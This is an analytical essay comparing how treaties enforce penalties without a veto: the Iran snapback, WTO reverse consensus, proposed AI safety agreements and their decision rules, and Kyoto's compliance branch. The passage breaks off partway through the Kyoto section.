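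Permanent members have once accepted a change to the Council's size that they had not voted for. In 1963 the General Assembly voted to enlarge the Council from eleven seats to fifteen. France and the Soviet Union voted against, and Britain and the United States abstained. By the end of August 1965, all four had ratified the change, mainly because they did not want to offend the many newly independent states that had asked for it. The amendment gave those states more seats but did not change the veto.

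## The case for sanctions that need no fresh vote: Iran and the World Trade Organization

The Security Council promised in advance to penalize Syria and North Korea, but both promises failed because each required a new resolution. Some treaty designers conclude that penalties should take effect unless members vote to stop them. A government that wants to protect a violator would then have to win a vote instead of blocking one.

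Diplomats have tried sanctions that need no fresh vote on a large scale at least twice. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran contained a "snapback", under which lifted UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. The WTO has used a similar rule, called reverse consensus, since 1995. Each rule removed the veto it targeted, but governments that disliked the results found other ways to obstruct them.

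### How the Iran snapback worked

In July 2015 Iran agreed with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union to limit its nuclear program in return for relief from sanctions. In resolution 2231, the UN Security Council (2015) ended its earlier sanctions on Iran. This was risky for the Western governments because Russia or China could veto new sanctions if Iran later cheated.

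The drafters dealt with this through a procedure that Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025) describes:

1. A party that believed another was in "significant non-performance" could complain to the deal's joint commission, which had up to 35 days to settle the matter.
2. If that failed, any state still taking part in the deal could notify the Security Council, which started a 30-day clock.
3. If no Council member proposed a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted within ten days, the Council's president had to propose one and put it to a vote.
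4. If the Council did not adopt the resolution within the 30 days, the old sanctions returned without any further decision.

The resolution in step 3 needed nine votes and no veto, like any other. But because it would have continued the relief, vetoing it brought the sanctions back. If fourteen members had wanted to keep the sanctions lifted and only France disagreed, France could have restored them by voting no, even though it could never have passed new ones. Russia and China could not have stopped this, because restoring the sanctions required no resolution that they could veto. The same "reverse veto" had kept the Iraq sanctions in place, but in Iran's case the drafters included it deliberately.

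They also made the right to use it expire on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal's formal adoption. A state could withdraw its complaint before the 30 days ran out, and the restored sanctions would not apply retroactively to contracts that companies had already signed with Iran.

Under the snapback, all the old sanctions returned together, so there was no small penalty for a small breach. Iran had also said it would stop keeping its side of the deal if the sanctions returned, so using the snapback would probably destroy the agreement it was meant to protect.

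Russia and China could accept the snapback of UN sanctions because the target was Iran. No permanent member has agreed to a snapback on itself.

### The American attempt of 2020

The United States left the deal in May 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions. In 2019 Iran began to exceed the deal's limits. In August 2020 the United States notified the Council that Iran was in significant non-performance. It particularly wanted to keep a UN arms embargo that was due to expire that October.

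The other members asked whether a state that had left the deal could still complain under it. A letter circulated by the United Nations (2020) defends the American position that it could, arguing that resolution 2231 names the United States among the states that may complain and that the Council chose to add no other condition. A legal memorandum published by Just Security (2020) replies that the United States had explicitly ended its participation, as the remaining parties all agreed.

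The American reading has some support in the wording, since the drafters could easily have written "current participants". But that reading would let a state abandon its commitments and keep the power to punish others for doing the same. The other parties probably did not intend that.

Nobody had the authority to rule on the question, so the other governments decided it by refusing to act. Thirteen of the fifteen Council members wrote to the Council's president about the American move, according to the United States Institute of Peace. Indonesia's ambassador, who was president that month, said he was "not in the position to take further action". Lederer (2020), in *UN security council rejects US call for sanctions against Iran*, reports that the American ambassador angrily accused opponents of supporting "terrorists".

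The 30 days passed without a vote. The United States declared that the sanctions were back, but almost every other government ignored the declaration, and the arms embargo expired on schedule. The next American administration withdrew the claim in February 2021. Even a penalty that needs no vote depends on other governments accepting that it was validly triggered.

### The European notice of 2025

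France, Germany and the United Kingdom had never left the deal, so they had a much better claim to use the snapback. They had started the dispute process in January 2020 but suspended it. By the summer of 2025 Iran had more than 8,400 kilograms of enriched uranium, over 40 times the agreed limit. It had enriched several hundred kilograms of this to 60 percent. The deal allowed 3.67 percent, and weapons-grade uranium is enriched to roughly 90 percent. In June the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance. Israel and the United States then bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and Iran stopped cooperating with inspectors.

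The three governments notified the Council on 28 August. Security Council Report notes that they wanted to finish before October, when Russia would take over the Council's presidency. They offered to extend the deadline if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for its most enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States.

The threat produced one visible concession, an agreement on resuming inspections that Iran signed with the IAEA on 9 September. Russia called this serious progress, but the agreement set no deadlines, and France complained that Iran still would not disclose where the uranium was.

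South Korea, the Council's president for September, proposed the required resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. On 19 September Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted for it, nine members voted against and two abstained (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*). The draft was five votes short of passing, so no veto was needed. A week later Russia and China proposed a six-month delay, and each member voted the same way. The sanctions returned on the evening of 27 September.

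The process took 30 days from the European notice, even though two permanent members objected. By comparison, the first sanctions in 2006 came 322 days after the IAEA's report.

But Iran had been exceeding the limits since 2019, so the penalty came more than six years after the breach, an even longer delay than the first time. European governments spent much of that time hoping to rescue the deal, which they could hardly do by imposing a penalty that would end it. An automatic procedure shortens only the time between a complaint and the penalty.

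### What the automatic return did not secure

After the second vote, the Russian delegate told the Council, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback" (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*). Russia argues that the Europeans skipped the deal's own dispute process. Iran, China and Russia argue that the Europeans broke their commitments first, by failing to deliver the promised economic benefits after the United States left. If the notice was invalid, resolution 2231 expired in October 2025 and no UN sanctions on Iran exist. Most other Council members consider the notice valid.

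The return of the sanctions also revived the committee that oversees them, known as the 1737 committee after the 2006 resolution that created it, but the committee has done very little. According to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026), the Council could not agree on a chair for it, and the dispute also delayed the choice of chairs for the Council's other committees. In April 2026 China and Russia opposed an American request to update the list of sanctioned people and companies.

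China and Russia had less success where they had no veto. In March the United States, as president of the Council, scheduled a briefing on the committee's work. China and Russia refused to approve the month's program, but the United States called the meeting anyway. Russia then demanded a vote on the agenda. That vote was procedural, so no one could veto it, and Russia and China lost by eleven to two. The Council then debated the committee, which still had no chair.

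Council members must agree unanimously on who sits on the expert panel (Nichols, 2026, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*). That rule let Russia and China keep the panel empty until they vetoed its renewal. They cannot end the committee this way because it has no fixed term, according to The Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly*. The sanctions and the committee continued by default, while the chair, the list and the panel needed fresh agreement and did not get it.

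States can also ignore the sanctions. The United States alleges that Russia violated the restored embargo by supplying Iran with attack helicopters in January 2026, according to an editorial by VOA, the American government's broadcaster. Russia denies that any embargo exists.

The dispute was no closer to a settlement that autumn. On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board voted to refer Iran to the Council again, The National (2026) reported. At the start of October the IAEA still could not verify the size or location of Iran's enriched uranium, according to Newsroom America. By then the United States was seeking a new multilateral body to monitor the sanctions (Massoud, 2026, *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*).

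### Separating the sanctions from the war

The war makes it hard to say what the restored sanctions have done to Iran. The United States and Israel began a new bombing campaign at the end of February 2026. Iran effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, and the United States blockaded Iranian ports. The two sides agreed a ceasefire in April, but the Associated Press was still describing the war as a stalemate in September. Iran's economic losses since February could have come from the bombing or the blockade as easily as from the sanctions.

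That leaves five months, from the end of September 2025 to the end of February 2026, to look for an effect. When the sanctions returned, experts told RFE/RL (2025) that the measures would hit Iran hard and weaken its currency. The rial was then at a record low of about 1.1 million to the dollar, and by the end of December it had fallen to about 1.4 million. The experts may have been right, but American sanctions, inflation and fear of another war were all pushing the rial down too. The UN sanctions contain no general ban on buying Iranian oil, and China kept buying it.

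Defenders of the snapback say that a contested sanction can still hurt its target, because governments and companies that take no side in the dispute may obey it. The best evidence is how other countries responded in the first few days. The European Union restored its ban on Iranian oil and its freeze on the assets of Iran's central bank. It might have done so without the UN, since in 2023 European governments had kept restrictions that the deal required them to lift. Turkey is a better test, because it had not joined the American or European sanctions. It ordered a freeze on the assets of Iranian people and companies tied to the nuclear program within a week of the UN sanctions' return.

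There is no sign that the restored sanctions improved Iran's nuclear conduct. Iran did not account for its uranium, and in November 2025 it declared its September agreement with the IAEA void. Five months is a short time to judge the sanctions by, and they may still be useful in bargaining. In the spring of 2026 the United States and Iran were reportedly close to a memorandum that would lead to talks on trading nuclear limits for sanctions relief. Iran would want the UN sanctions lifted as part of that relief, though the American ones probably matter more to it.

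### Reverse consensus in trade disputes

The WTO had to solve a similar problem. Under its predecessor, the GATT, a panel of experts could find that a government had broken the rules, but the finding took effect only if every member accepted it, so the losing government could block it. Retaliation also needed the members' approval, which they gave only once in 47 years. In 1952 they allowed the Netherlands to retaliate against American limits on dairy imports, but it never did.

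When governments created the WTO, they reversed the rule, so members now adopt a panel's ruling unless all of them, including the winner, agree to reject it. The loser gets a reasonable period to comply, usually no more than fifteen months. If it doesn't comply, the winner can ask to suspend trade concessions, for example by raising tariffs on the loser's goods. Arbitrators settle any dispute about the amount, and members then authorize the retaliation unless they all agree not to. The winner has no reason to vote against its own request, so authorization is close to automatic.

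WTO retaliation is more flexible than the Iran snapback because the arbitrators match it to the harm the violation is still causing. A small breach therefore leads to a small penalty. But the country that wins the case gets nothing for harm done before the deadline to comply, so a government can break a rule for as long as the case lasts and then stop without any penalty.

Four cases that the United States lost show how much depends on who won. The amounts are the sanctions each winner could impose per year.

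| Winner | American measure | Authorized retaliation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Tax breaks for exporters | $4 billion | The EU imposed tariffs in March 2004, and Congress repealed the tax breaks that October |
| Canada and Mexico | Labels showing where meat came from | About $1 billion | Congress repealed the rule in December 2015, before any tariffs |
| Brazil | Cotton subsidies | About $830 million for 2010 | The United States paid Brazil $147 million a year to hold off |
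| Antigua | Ban on foreign internet gambling | $21 million | Antigua did not retaliate, and the ban remained |

The first two cases suggest that sanctions can work on great powers. The EU started with tariffs of 5 percent and added a percentage point every month, which gave American exporters a growing reason to lobby Congress. In the meat case, Congress acted eleven days after the arbitrators set the amount. But both disputes took about seven years, which is a long time to wait if the violation can do irreversible damage.

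Brazil's case shows that a rich state can pay instead of complying. The American government found it easier to make the payments than to confront its cotton farmers, and it kept most of the subsidies until Congress rewrote the farm law in 2014.

Antigua had asked for $3.4 billion a year. The arbitrators allowed it $21 million, about what the American economy produced every forty seconds in 2013. The award was small because arbitrators measure the winning country's loss, and a country with fewer than 100,000 people can't lose much by American standards.

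Since tariffs would have hurt Antigua more than the United States, the arbitrators allowed it to suspend protection of American copyrights, patents and trademarks, and the WTO's members formally authorized this in January 2013. Antigua could in principle have sold American films and music without paying the owners, but more than a decade later it had still not done so. American officials had called such sales government-authorized piracy and warned that they would put off foreign investors.

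No other member could retaliate on Antigua's behalf, because the right to retaliate belongs only to the member that won the case. In 2002 Mexico proposed letting winners sell that right to members better able to use it. Antigua might have found a buyer in Europe or China, but the members never adopted the proposal.

### How the Appellate Body stopped working

A government that loses before a WTO panel can appeal to the Appellate Body, which should have seven members serving four-year terms. Three of them hear each appeal. The WTO's drafters removed the losing government's veto over rulings, but they left appointments to the Appellate Body to ordinary consensus among member governments, so any one government can block an appointment.

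The United States has blocked appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body under presidents of both parties. It complained that the body missed its deadlines, treated its own past rulings as binding and created obligations that governments had never accepted. Some other WTO members shared parts of this criticism. The Obama administration blocked one judge's reappointment in 2016, and since 2017 the United States has blocked every appointment. On 10 December 2019 the terms of two of the last three judges ended, leaving too few to hear a new appeal. The last judge departed in November 2020. About 130 governments have asked repeatedly to restart the appointments.

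A ruling can't be adopted while an appeal is pending, so a government that loses can now appeal to a body with no judges and leave the case there indefinitely. Reverse consensus never applies, because there is no final ruling to adopt. In December 2022 panels found that American tariffs on steel and aluminum broke WTO rules, and the United States appealed the following month. Less powerful states can do this too, as Indonesia did after losing to the EU over its ban on exporting nickel ore. Governments have left around thirty rulings under appeal in this way.

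Some governments have found partial substitutes. More than fifty WTO members, counting each EU country, have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves. They include China but not the United States. In 2021 the EU also gave itself the power to retaliate when a government that has lost a case blocks the ruling with an appeal nobody can hear. This power restores some deterrence, but the EU uses it without the WTO's authorization and decides for itself how much retaliation is fair.

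### Defaults for appointments and budgets

In both systems, powerful governments can no longer veto the penalty itself, but they can still block the appointment of the people needed to run it. They can also obstruct it by restricting funding. In late 2019 the United States held up the WTO's next budget until members agreed to cut spending on the Appellate Body's pay to 100,000 Swiss francs, and in 2025 it stopped paying its dues for months.

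Drafters could prevent disputes over appointments from stopping enforcement. If the two sides in a WTO dispute can't agree on who should sit on the first panel, either can ask the organization's director-general to choose, so panels still hear cases while the Appellate Body is empty. A treaty could similarly keep judges and inspectors in office until members agree on replacements, and continue last year's budget until members pass a new one. Resolution 2231 could have made the Iran expert panel permanent and let the Secretary-General appoint its members. Russia and China might have refused such terms in 2015, but they accepted the snapback.

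None of this would force a great power to comply with a decision. The law of the sea treaty has a default for appointing arbitrators, which worked when the Philippines brought a case against China in 2013. China refused to take part, so the president of the treaty's permanent tribunal appointed the missing arbitrators. The panel ruled in 2016 that China had unlawfully kept Filipino fishermen away from Scarborough Shoal, a reef in the South China Sea. China called the ruling void, and its coast guard has continued to drive Filipino boats away.

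## What proposed AI agreements would do about violations

An agreement on advanced AI would mainly have to restrain the United States and China. Both have ignored international rulings against them, the United States over Nicaragua and China over Scarborough Shoal. The AI instruments that governments have adopted so far contain no penalties to enforce against either country. Researchers have drafted agreements that include consequences for violations, and the drafts differ most in who decides whether a state has broken the rules.

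### Instruments without penalties

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, was the first binding treaty on AI. Its parties must keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Each party must report on its measures within two years of joining and periodically after that. The reports go to a conference of the parties, which can make recommendations and help parties settle disputes but has no power to penalize anyone.

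The convention also does not cover national defense, and parties need not apply it to work that protects their national security, provided the work respects international law. A government that trained a dangerous model inside an intelligence agency would probably not violate it. Parties can also choose whether to apply the convention's principles directly to private companies or address them in some other way. These terms probably made the treaty easier to sign, and the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union all signed on the first day.

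The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026 is weaker still, because it is a political declaration, not a treaty. The leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed it, along with ten companies and four research and advocacy groups, according to Anadolu Agency's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026). The companies included Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

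*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the companies promised shutdown mechanisms and, "where appropriate", outside testing. The Call has no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the French AI safety group CeSIA complained that it lacks enforcement power. The words "where appropriate" leave a company largely free to decide whether it has kept its promise. An American company that broke its promise might still be penalized, since the US Federal Trade Commission can act against businesses that mislead their customers. But that penalty would come from American consumer law, and no other signatory could trigger it.

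### The argument over a Paris-style accord

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews several proposals to build an AI agreement the way governments built the climate treaties. Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues, for example, want a framework convention, which would set general aims and leave the details to later agreements, as the 1992 climate convention did. Other researchers point to the looser collection of treaties, scientific panels, UN agencies and business coalitions that now deals with climate change.

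The proposal closest to the Paris Agreement would have each state write its own AI safety plan, publish it and submit to regular review. Its supporters argue that the leading powers will accept nothing stricter for now. Even a plan that the American or Chinese government wrote for itself would go beyond its current obligations to other states.

Supporters can also argue that nobody yet knows what the rules should be. Most proposals regulate AI models by how much computation developers use to train them, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. The thresholds in the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review range from 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference. Tests of what a finished model can do are also immature. The UK's AI Security Institute, which runs many of these tests, has said they can't yet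 be used to certify that a system is safe. A treaty that set one limit today could easily set the wrong one, whereas governments could revise their national plans.

The ozone treaties give this argument some support. In 1985 governments adopted a framework convention with no targets, and two years later they added the Montreal Protocol. The climate treaties are less encouraging. The Paris Agreement came 23 years after the 1992 convention and still has no penalties.

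Critics object that self-chosen pledges suit harms that build up gradually. If ten countries of equal size promise equal emissions cuts and one does nothing, the world still gets nine-tenths of the total cut, and the tenth country can make up the difference in its next plan. But if the same ten promise not to build an AI system that could escape human control and one builds it anyway, the other nine may gain nothing from keeping their promise.

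The Paris Agreement's five-year cycle would also be slow for AI. One study cited by Scholefield and colleagues recommends revising compute thresholds every couple of months, because better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed for a given ability.

The objection is only as strong as the case for expecting a single catastrophic breach. The harms from AI-assisted fraud and biased automated decisions accumulate much as emissions do, and a Paris-style accord could plausibly help with both. People who think a catastrophe is very unlikely, or that smaller accidents would give ample warning, also have good reason to prefer an accord that most states would join. But such an accord offers very little to people who expect the first serious accident to be irreversible, because it would review pledges only afterward.

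### Certifying states and restricting their trade

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify states instead of companies. Its auditors would check whether a government had put the agreed safety standards into law and could enforce them. One possible standard would require a license to train any model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP or to run a data center with more than about 1,000 specialized chips. National regulators would deal with the companies, partly because governments would not want foreign inspectors learning their leading companies' secrets.

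A state that failed the audit would lose trade. Certified states would refuse imports whose supply chains included AI from uncertified states, and could also stop selling AI chips to those states. Aviation already works roughly this way. A UN agency audits how well each country oversees its airlines, and the US Federal Aviation Administration can bar airlines from a country that falls short.

In the stricter version of the proposal, a state must write these trade restrictions into its own law to be certified. If Brazil lost its certificate and Argentina wanted to keep buying Brazilian software, Argentina would have to change its law and could then lose its own certificate. Trager and colleagues say that enforcement becomes "the default outcome", since states would have to make an effort to avoid it. This resembles the WTO's reverse consensus, with national laws taking the place of a vote.

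The default applies only after a certificate has been withheld, and Trager and colleagues leave open who would decide this. They consider a UN agency, an independent nonprofit and a partnership of governments and companies, and discuss weighted votes, permanent seats and decisions by consensus. An article on Völkerrechtsblog, a blog about international law, compares four models for such an organization and favors an intergovernmental one that includes experts and civil society. If the certifying organization decided by consensus, a state could block the loss of its own certificate.

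Trager and colleagues acknowledge that this is harder to settle for AI than for aviation or nuclear power, where the great powers mostly wanted the same thing. They also warn that if a state with a large market left the stricter version, others might follow, and the agreement could weaken or collapse.

The scheme also covers only civilian AI, so it would not apply to a model that an army or intelligence service built under direct state authority. And as more companies use AI to design products and write software, it gets harder to determine which goods contain AI from an uncertified state. A broad definition could turn the penalty into a near-total embargo, which governments would hesitate to impose, but a narrow one would let most trade continue.

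Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, avoids the second problem by restricting only chips. His Secure Chips Agreement would build on existing export controls to bar states without certified regulation of frontier AI (the most advanced models) from importing advanced chips. Customs officials can identify a chip much more easily than they can trace the AI behind a piece of software. But the penalty would depend on the few places that make advanced chips or the machines that produce them, including Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the United States. Any one of them could weaken the penalty by continuing to sell.

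### Letting safety institutes pause development

Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that would rely on AI safety institutes, the bodies that several governments have set up to test advanced models. The institutes would set a compute threshold and test models above it during development. If they determined that a model posed an unacceptable risk, member states would have to make sure its development stopped. The treaty would ideally cover both military and civilian models, and Scholefield and colleagues think it could work only with the United States and China as members.

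Because an institute would examine the model itself, it could act before any harm occurred. A government could also enforce a pause against a company fairly easily by ordering the firms that rent out computing power to refuse it service, much as port officials detained tankers without the right certificate.

The recommendations include no penalty for a state that refuses to order the pause. Scholefield and colleagues write that states "bear ultimate responsibility for enforcing provisions", which includes pausing development. They suggest trade and shared benefits as incentives to join. Like Trager and colleagues, they cite the 2022 study of 53 treaties in support, but that study's finding on enforcement outside trade and finance came from only two treaties, so it is weak support for either design.

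The institutes might also not be independent enough to rule against their own governments. The most revealing tests require access to a model's inner workings, and Scholefield and colleagues note that an institute may get this access only for models from its own country. The American institute would then judge American models, and the others would have to accept its results. If the American government wanted a military project to continue, it could pressure the institute, replace its director or ignore the finding. China had no official national institute when Scholefield and colleagues wrote, though they list five Chinese organizations doing similar work.

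The recommendations are also unclear about what happens when the evidence is mixed. Developers must convince the institutes that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but the duty to pause arises only if the institutes determine that it does. An institute might find that a model can answer expert questions about viruses but be unable to tell whether the model would help a beginner make a weapon. The developer would then have failed to show that the model is safe, even though the institute had not determined that the risk was unacceptable. Such results are likely to be common, and a government that wanted development to continue would naturally say that the duty to pause had not arisen.

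### A council of the United States and China

The most detailed enforcement clauses come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit whose researchers think that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would probably lead to human extinction. In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a full draft agreement with commentary. They argue that a breakout to superintelligence "cannot be allowed to happen even once".

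The draft bans training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for those above 10<sup>22</sup>. This would stop work that is routine today. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about four times the upper limit to train its R1 model.

The draft also prohibits groups of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s running at their full theoretical speed would need about two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, so a state would probably have to break the rule on chips before it could break the ban on training. That would give other states two chances to catch it.

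Under Article II, no one would have to prove what a violator intended, because unauthorized AI development that exceeds the limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". Arguments over whether Iran's nuclear program was meant for power stations or bombs delayed action for years, and this rule would remove that kind of dispute.

An Executive Council would decide on violations, initially with two members, the United States and China. Under Article III, "All proactive Executive Council decisions require consensus among members." Either member can also veto what the agreement's technical staff decide. Under Article XI, a dispute would proceed in these steps:

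1. A party that suspects another of a violation notifies it, which must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days.
2. If the suspicion remains, the first party can ask the council to examine the matter and can request an inspection.
3. If the council "determines there was a violation of the Agreement", it can require closer monitoring or make the violator give up AI hardware.
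4. The council can also "Call for sanctions" or "Recommend Parties take Protective Actions under Article XII".

These deadlines are short, but they apply only to the accused state. Article XI sets no deadline for the council, where a case against one of its members would stall.

The draft doesn't define "proactive", but a finding of violation would almost certainly qualify. The United States or China could then block a finding against itself. Neither Article III nor Article XI requires an accused member to abstain. An inspection at short notice also "requires approval by consensus of the Executive Council", and the state under inspection must approve the inspectors. Even if the Executive Council acted, it could only call for sanctions, whereas the Security Council can order them.

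Scher and colleagues chose this arrangement because, they say, power over the agreement should reflect "underlying geopolitical realities" and fewer members could change the rules faster. The drafters of the UN Charter gave a similar reason for the veto in 1945. The agreement's council could work well against a third country if the United States and China agreed, but it could not act against those two states, which have the most advanced AI.

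MIRI researchers were also behind another version, which has no veto. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by two of them, proposes a council of fifteen. The five permanent members of the Security Council hold seats, and a conference of all the parties elects the other ten. A majority can approve an inspection, so if all fifteen voted, eight could send inspectors to an American or Chinese data center. A meeting needs two-thirds of the members, or ten, so the permanent members could prevent one by staying away only if a sixth member joined them.

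The United States and China would have less reason to accept the majority-vote version, because each could be outvoted. They might sign the version in which neither can be found in breach without its own consent.

### Acting without the council

Article XII of the draft by Scher and colleagues avoids the veto by letting states act without a vote in the council. If there is "credible evidence" that a state or anyone else is working toward superintelligence in violation of the rules, "a State Party may undertake Protective Actions that are necessary and proportionate". The target can be a party to the agreement, an outsider or a state that has withdrawn.

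Scher and colleagues describe the first responses as "standard tools of international pressure such as diplomacy and economic sanctions". Article XII lists trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an "Appeal to the UN Security Council for action". A permanent member could veto the requested action, but it could not stop another state from restricting its own trade. Later responses include sabotage by hackers, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centers. A state can skip the milder steps in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations", and would probably decide for itself when to do so.

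The acting state has to explain publicly what it is targeting and what would make it stop. The council then reviews the action and can find it unnecessary or disproportionate, but this finding presumably needs consensus too. If so, the United States could block a finding against itself after bombing a data center on weak evidence, while a smaller state could not.

The legal basis for the military measures is doubtful. Scher and colleagues rely on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs". Training an AI model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense, and many governments deny that a state may strike first against a threat that is still developing. Parties to the agreement could promise not to treat such strikes as aggression, but that promise would not bind a state outside it. The Charter also overrides any treaty that conflicts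 with it.

To deter a great power from violating the agreement, the draft relies on fear of what a rival might do. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that the threat deters better if the treaty spells it out. Just Security's *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026) argues that mutual restraint is rational for both countries. If so, each might comply out of self-interest, and the threat would seldom matter.

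Dodge and Hochberg (2026) expect the opposite. They argue that China favors AI arms control because it intends to cheat, knowing that American law would make American companies comply. They cite as a precedent Germany's conduct under the Treaty of Versailles, which limited its armed forces after the First World War. Their claim about Chinese intentions is hard to test, but any state could cheat in the way they describe if an agreement relied on states to report on themselves. Scher and colleagues also assume that the two governments distrust each other, and their draft lets each use its own intelligence services to check on the other.

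A state could still face these measures after leaving the agreement. Article XV requires twelve months' notice, during which the departing state must hand over its large chip clusters or make them permanently inoperable. If it later works toward superintelligence, it "remains subject to Protective Actions".

Scher and colleagues also mention two penalties built into the hardware, though they left both out of the draft. The United States and China could install switches in each other's chip clusters that let either country permanently shut down the other's. Or chipmakers could build chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licenses, so a country that withdrew would lose the use of its chips once the others stopped renewing. A violator could not block either penalty with a vote, but a government would have to trust its rival not to use the switch during an unrelated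 crisis.

Each party's national law would have to punish individuals who do forbidden research, and a footnote raises the possibility of treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity. Opinio Juris' *Enforcing an AI Moratorium* (2025) looks for lessons in the International Criminal Court, which also tries individuals. That court has no police and relies on governments to make arrests, so a researcher working for a government that wanted the research would be unlikely to be arrested at home.

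### Where governments stand in December 2026

No government has adopted any of these drafts, but pressure for some kind of agreement has grown. In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, published in September, the lawyers Koh and Walton (2026) called for urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. Governments have mostly responded with plans for oversight and cooperation.

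In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" of AI. A government with that position is unlikely to accept a council that could penalize it, even if it had a veto.

Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025. Its stated purposes are cooperation, wider access to AI and common rules. The announcement included no penalty for states that break those rules. China would gain influence over the rules by hosting the organization, and developing countries would gain access to technology. The organization could in principle later penalize violators by withdrawing that access, as has been done with technical assistance in the nuclear field.

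Finland and Norway, which signed the Paris Call, want an international body to monitor AI. Such a body could expose a breach, but other states or institutions would still have to penalize the violator.

On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework on AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Independent oversight would not in itself penalize violations. Guterres is about to leave office after ten years (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, 2026), so a successor will have to turn the call into negotiations.

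Britain did not sign the Paris Call on 9 November, but it wanted to take international AI standards to the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026). On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham named the plan the Manchester Compact. His office listed its subjects as human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, but did not list penalties. The G20 works by consensus and its declarations are not binding, so the United States or China could block the compact, or sign it and then ignore it without legal consequence.

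### Who decides and who could block the decision

| Agreement or proposal | Who decides | Trigger | Consequence | Who could block it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | The parties to a dispute, by negotiation | Disagreement over the treaty | Recommendations or a settlement, with no penalty | Either party to the dispute |
| Paris Call | Each signatory, for itself | None specified | None | No decision to block |
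| AI accord modeled on the Paris Agreement | A review committee | A missing plan or report | Questions and publicity | Committee members who object to naming a state |
| Trager and colleagues | An international organization whose voting rules remain open | A state fails an audit of its AI regulation | Loss of AI trade with certified states | Depends on the voting rules; a large market could also leave |
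| Belfield | An international AI agency | A state lacks certified regulation | No imports of advanced chips | A chip-exporting state that keeps selling |
| Scholefield and colleagues | AI safety institutes | A model poses unacceptable risk | The state must pause development, with no penalty if it refuses | The developer's own government |
| Scher and colleagues, council decision | The United States and China, by consensus | A violation of the agreement | Monitoring, loss of hardware, a call for sanctions | The United States or China |
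| Scher and colleagues, Protective Actions | Any party, acting alone | Credible evidence of work toward superintelligence | Sanctions first, then sabotage or force | Nobody in advance |
| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | A majority of a fifteen-member council | A request to inspect a suspected site | An inspection | Eight members voting no, or six staying away |
| Manchester Compact | Not yet settled | Not yet settled | No penalty among its announced subjects | Any G20 member |

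## Do penalties drive states out of agreements?

Supporters of a Paris-style AI accord assume that the leading powers would refuse an agreement that could punish them. The governments that designed the Paris Agreement made a similar assumption about climate change, with the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 in mind. Kyoto set binding emissions targets for richer countries and had a committee that could penalize them, and Canada withdrew. Before Kyoto took effect, Brunnée (2003), in *The Kyoto Protocol*, asked whether the treaty would become a testing ground for theories of compliance. It did, but Canada's withdrawal is weaker evidence against penalties than it first appears.

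### Kyoto's penalties

Kyoto gave each richer country an allowance, the amount of greenhouse gas it could emit from 2008 to 2012. Canada's was 94 percent of its 1990 emissions for each of the five years. A country that expected to exceed its allowance could buy spare allowances from other countries, or credits from projects abroad. The country had 100 days to finish buying after experts reviewed its final emissions inventory, according to UNFCCC's *An Introduction to the Kyoto Protocol Compliance Mechanism*.

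An enforcement branch of ten members then dealt with any country still over its allowance. Unlike the Paris committee, it could take up one party's complaint against another. Under the rules in UNFCCC's *Procedures and mechanisms relating to compliance under the Kyoto Protocol* (2005), the branch had to declare the country in breach and then:

- deduct 1.3 times the excess from its allowance for the next period;
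- require a plan for meeting its next target;
- suspend its right to sell allowances.

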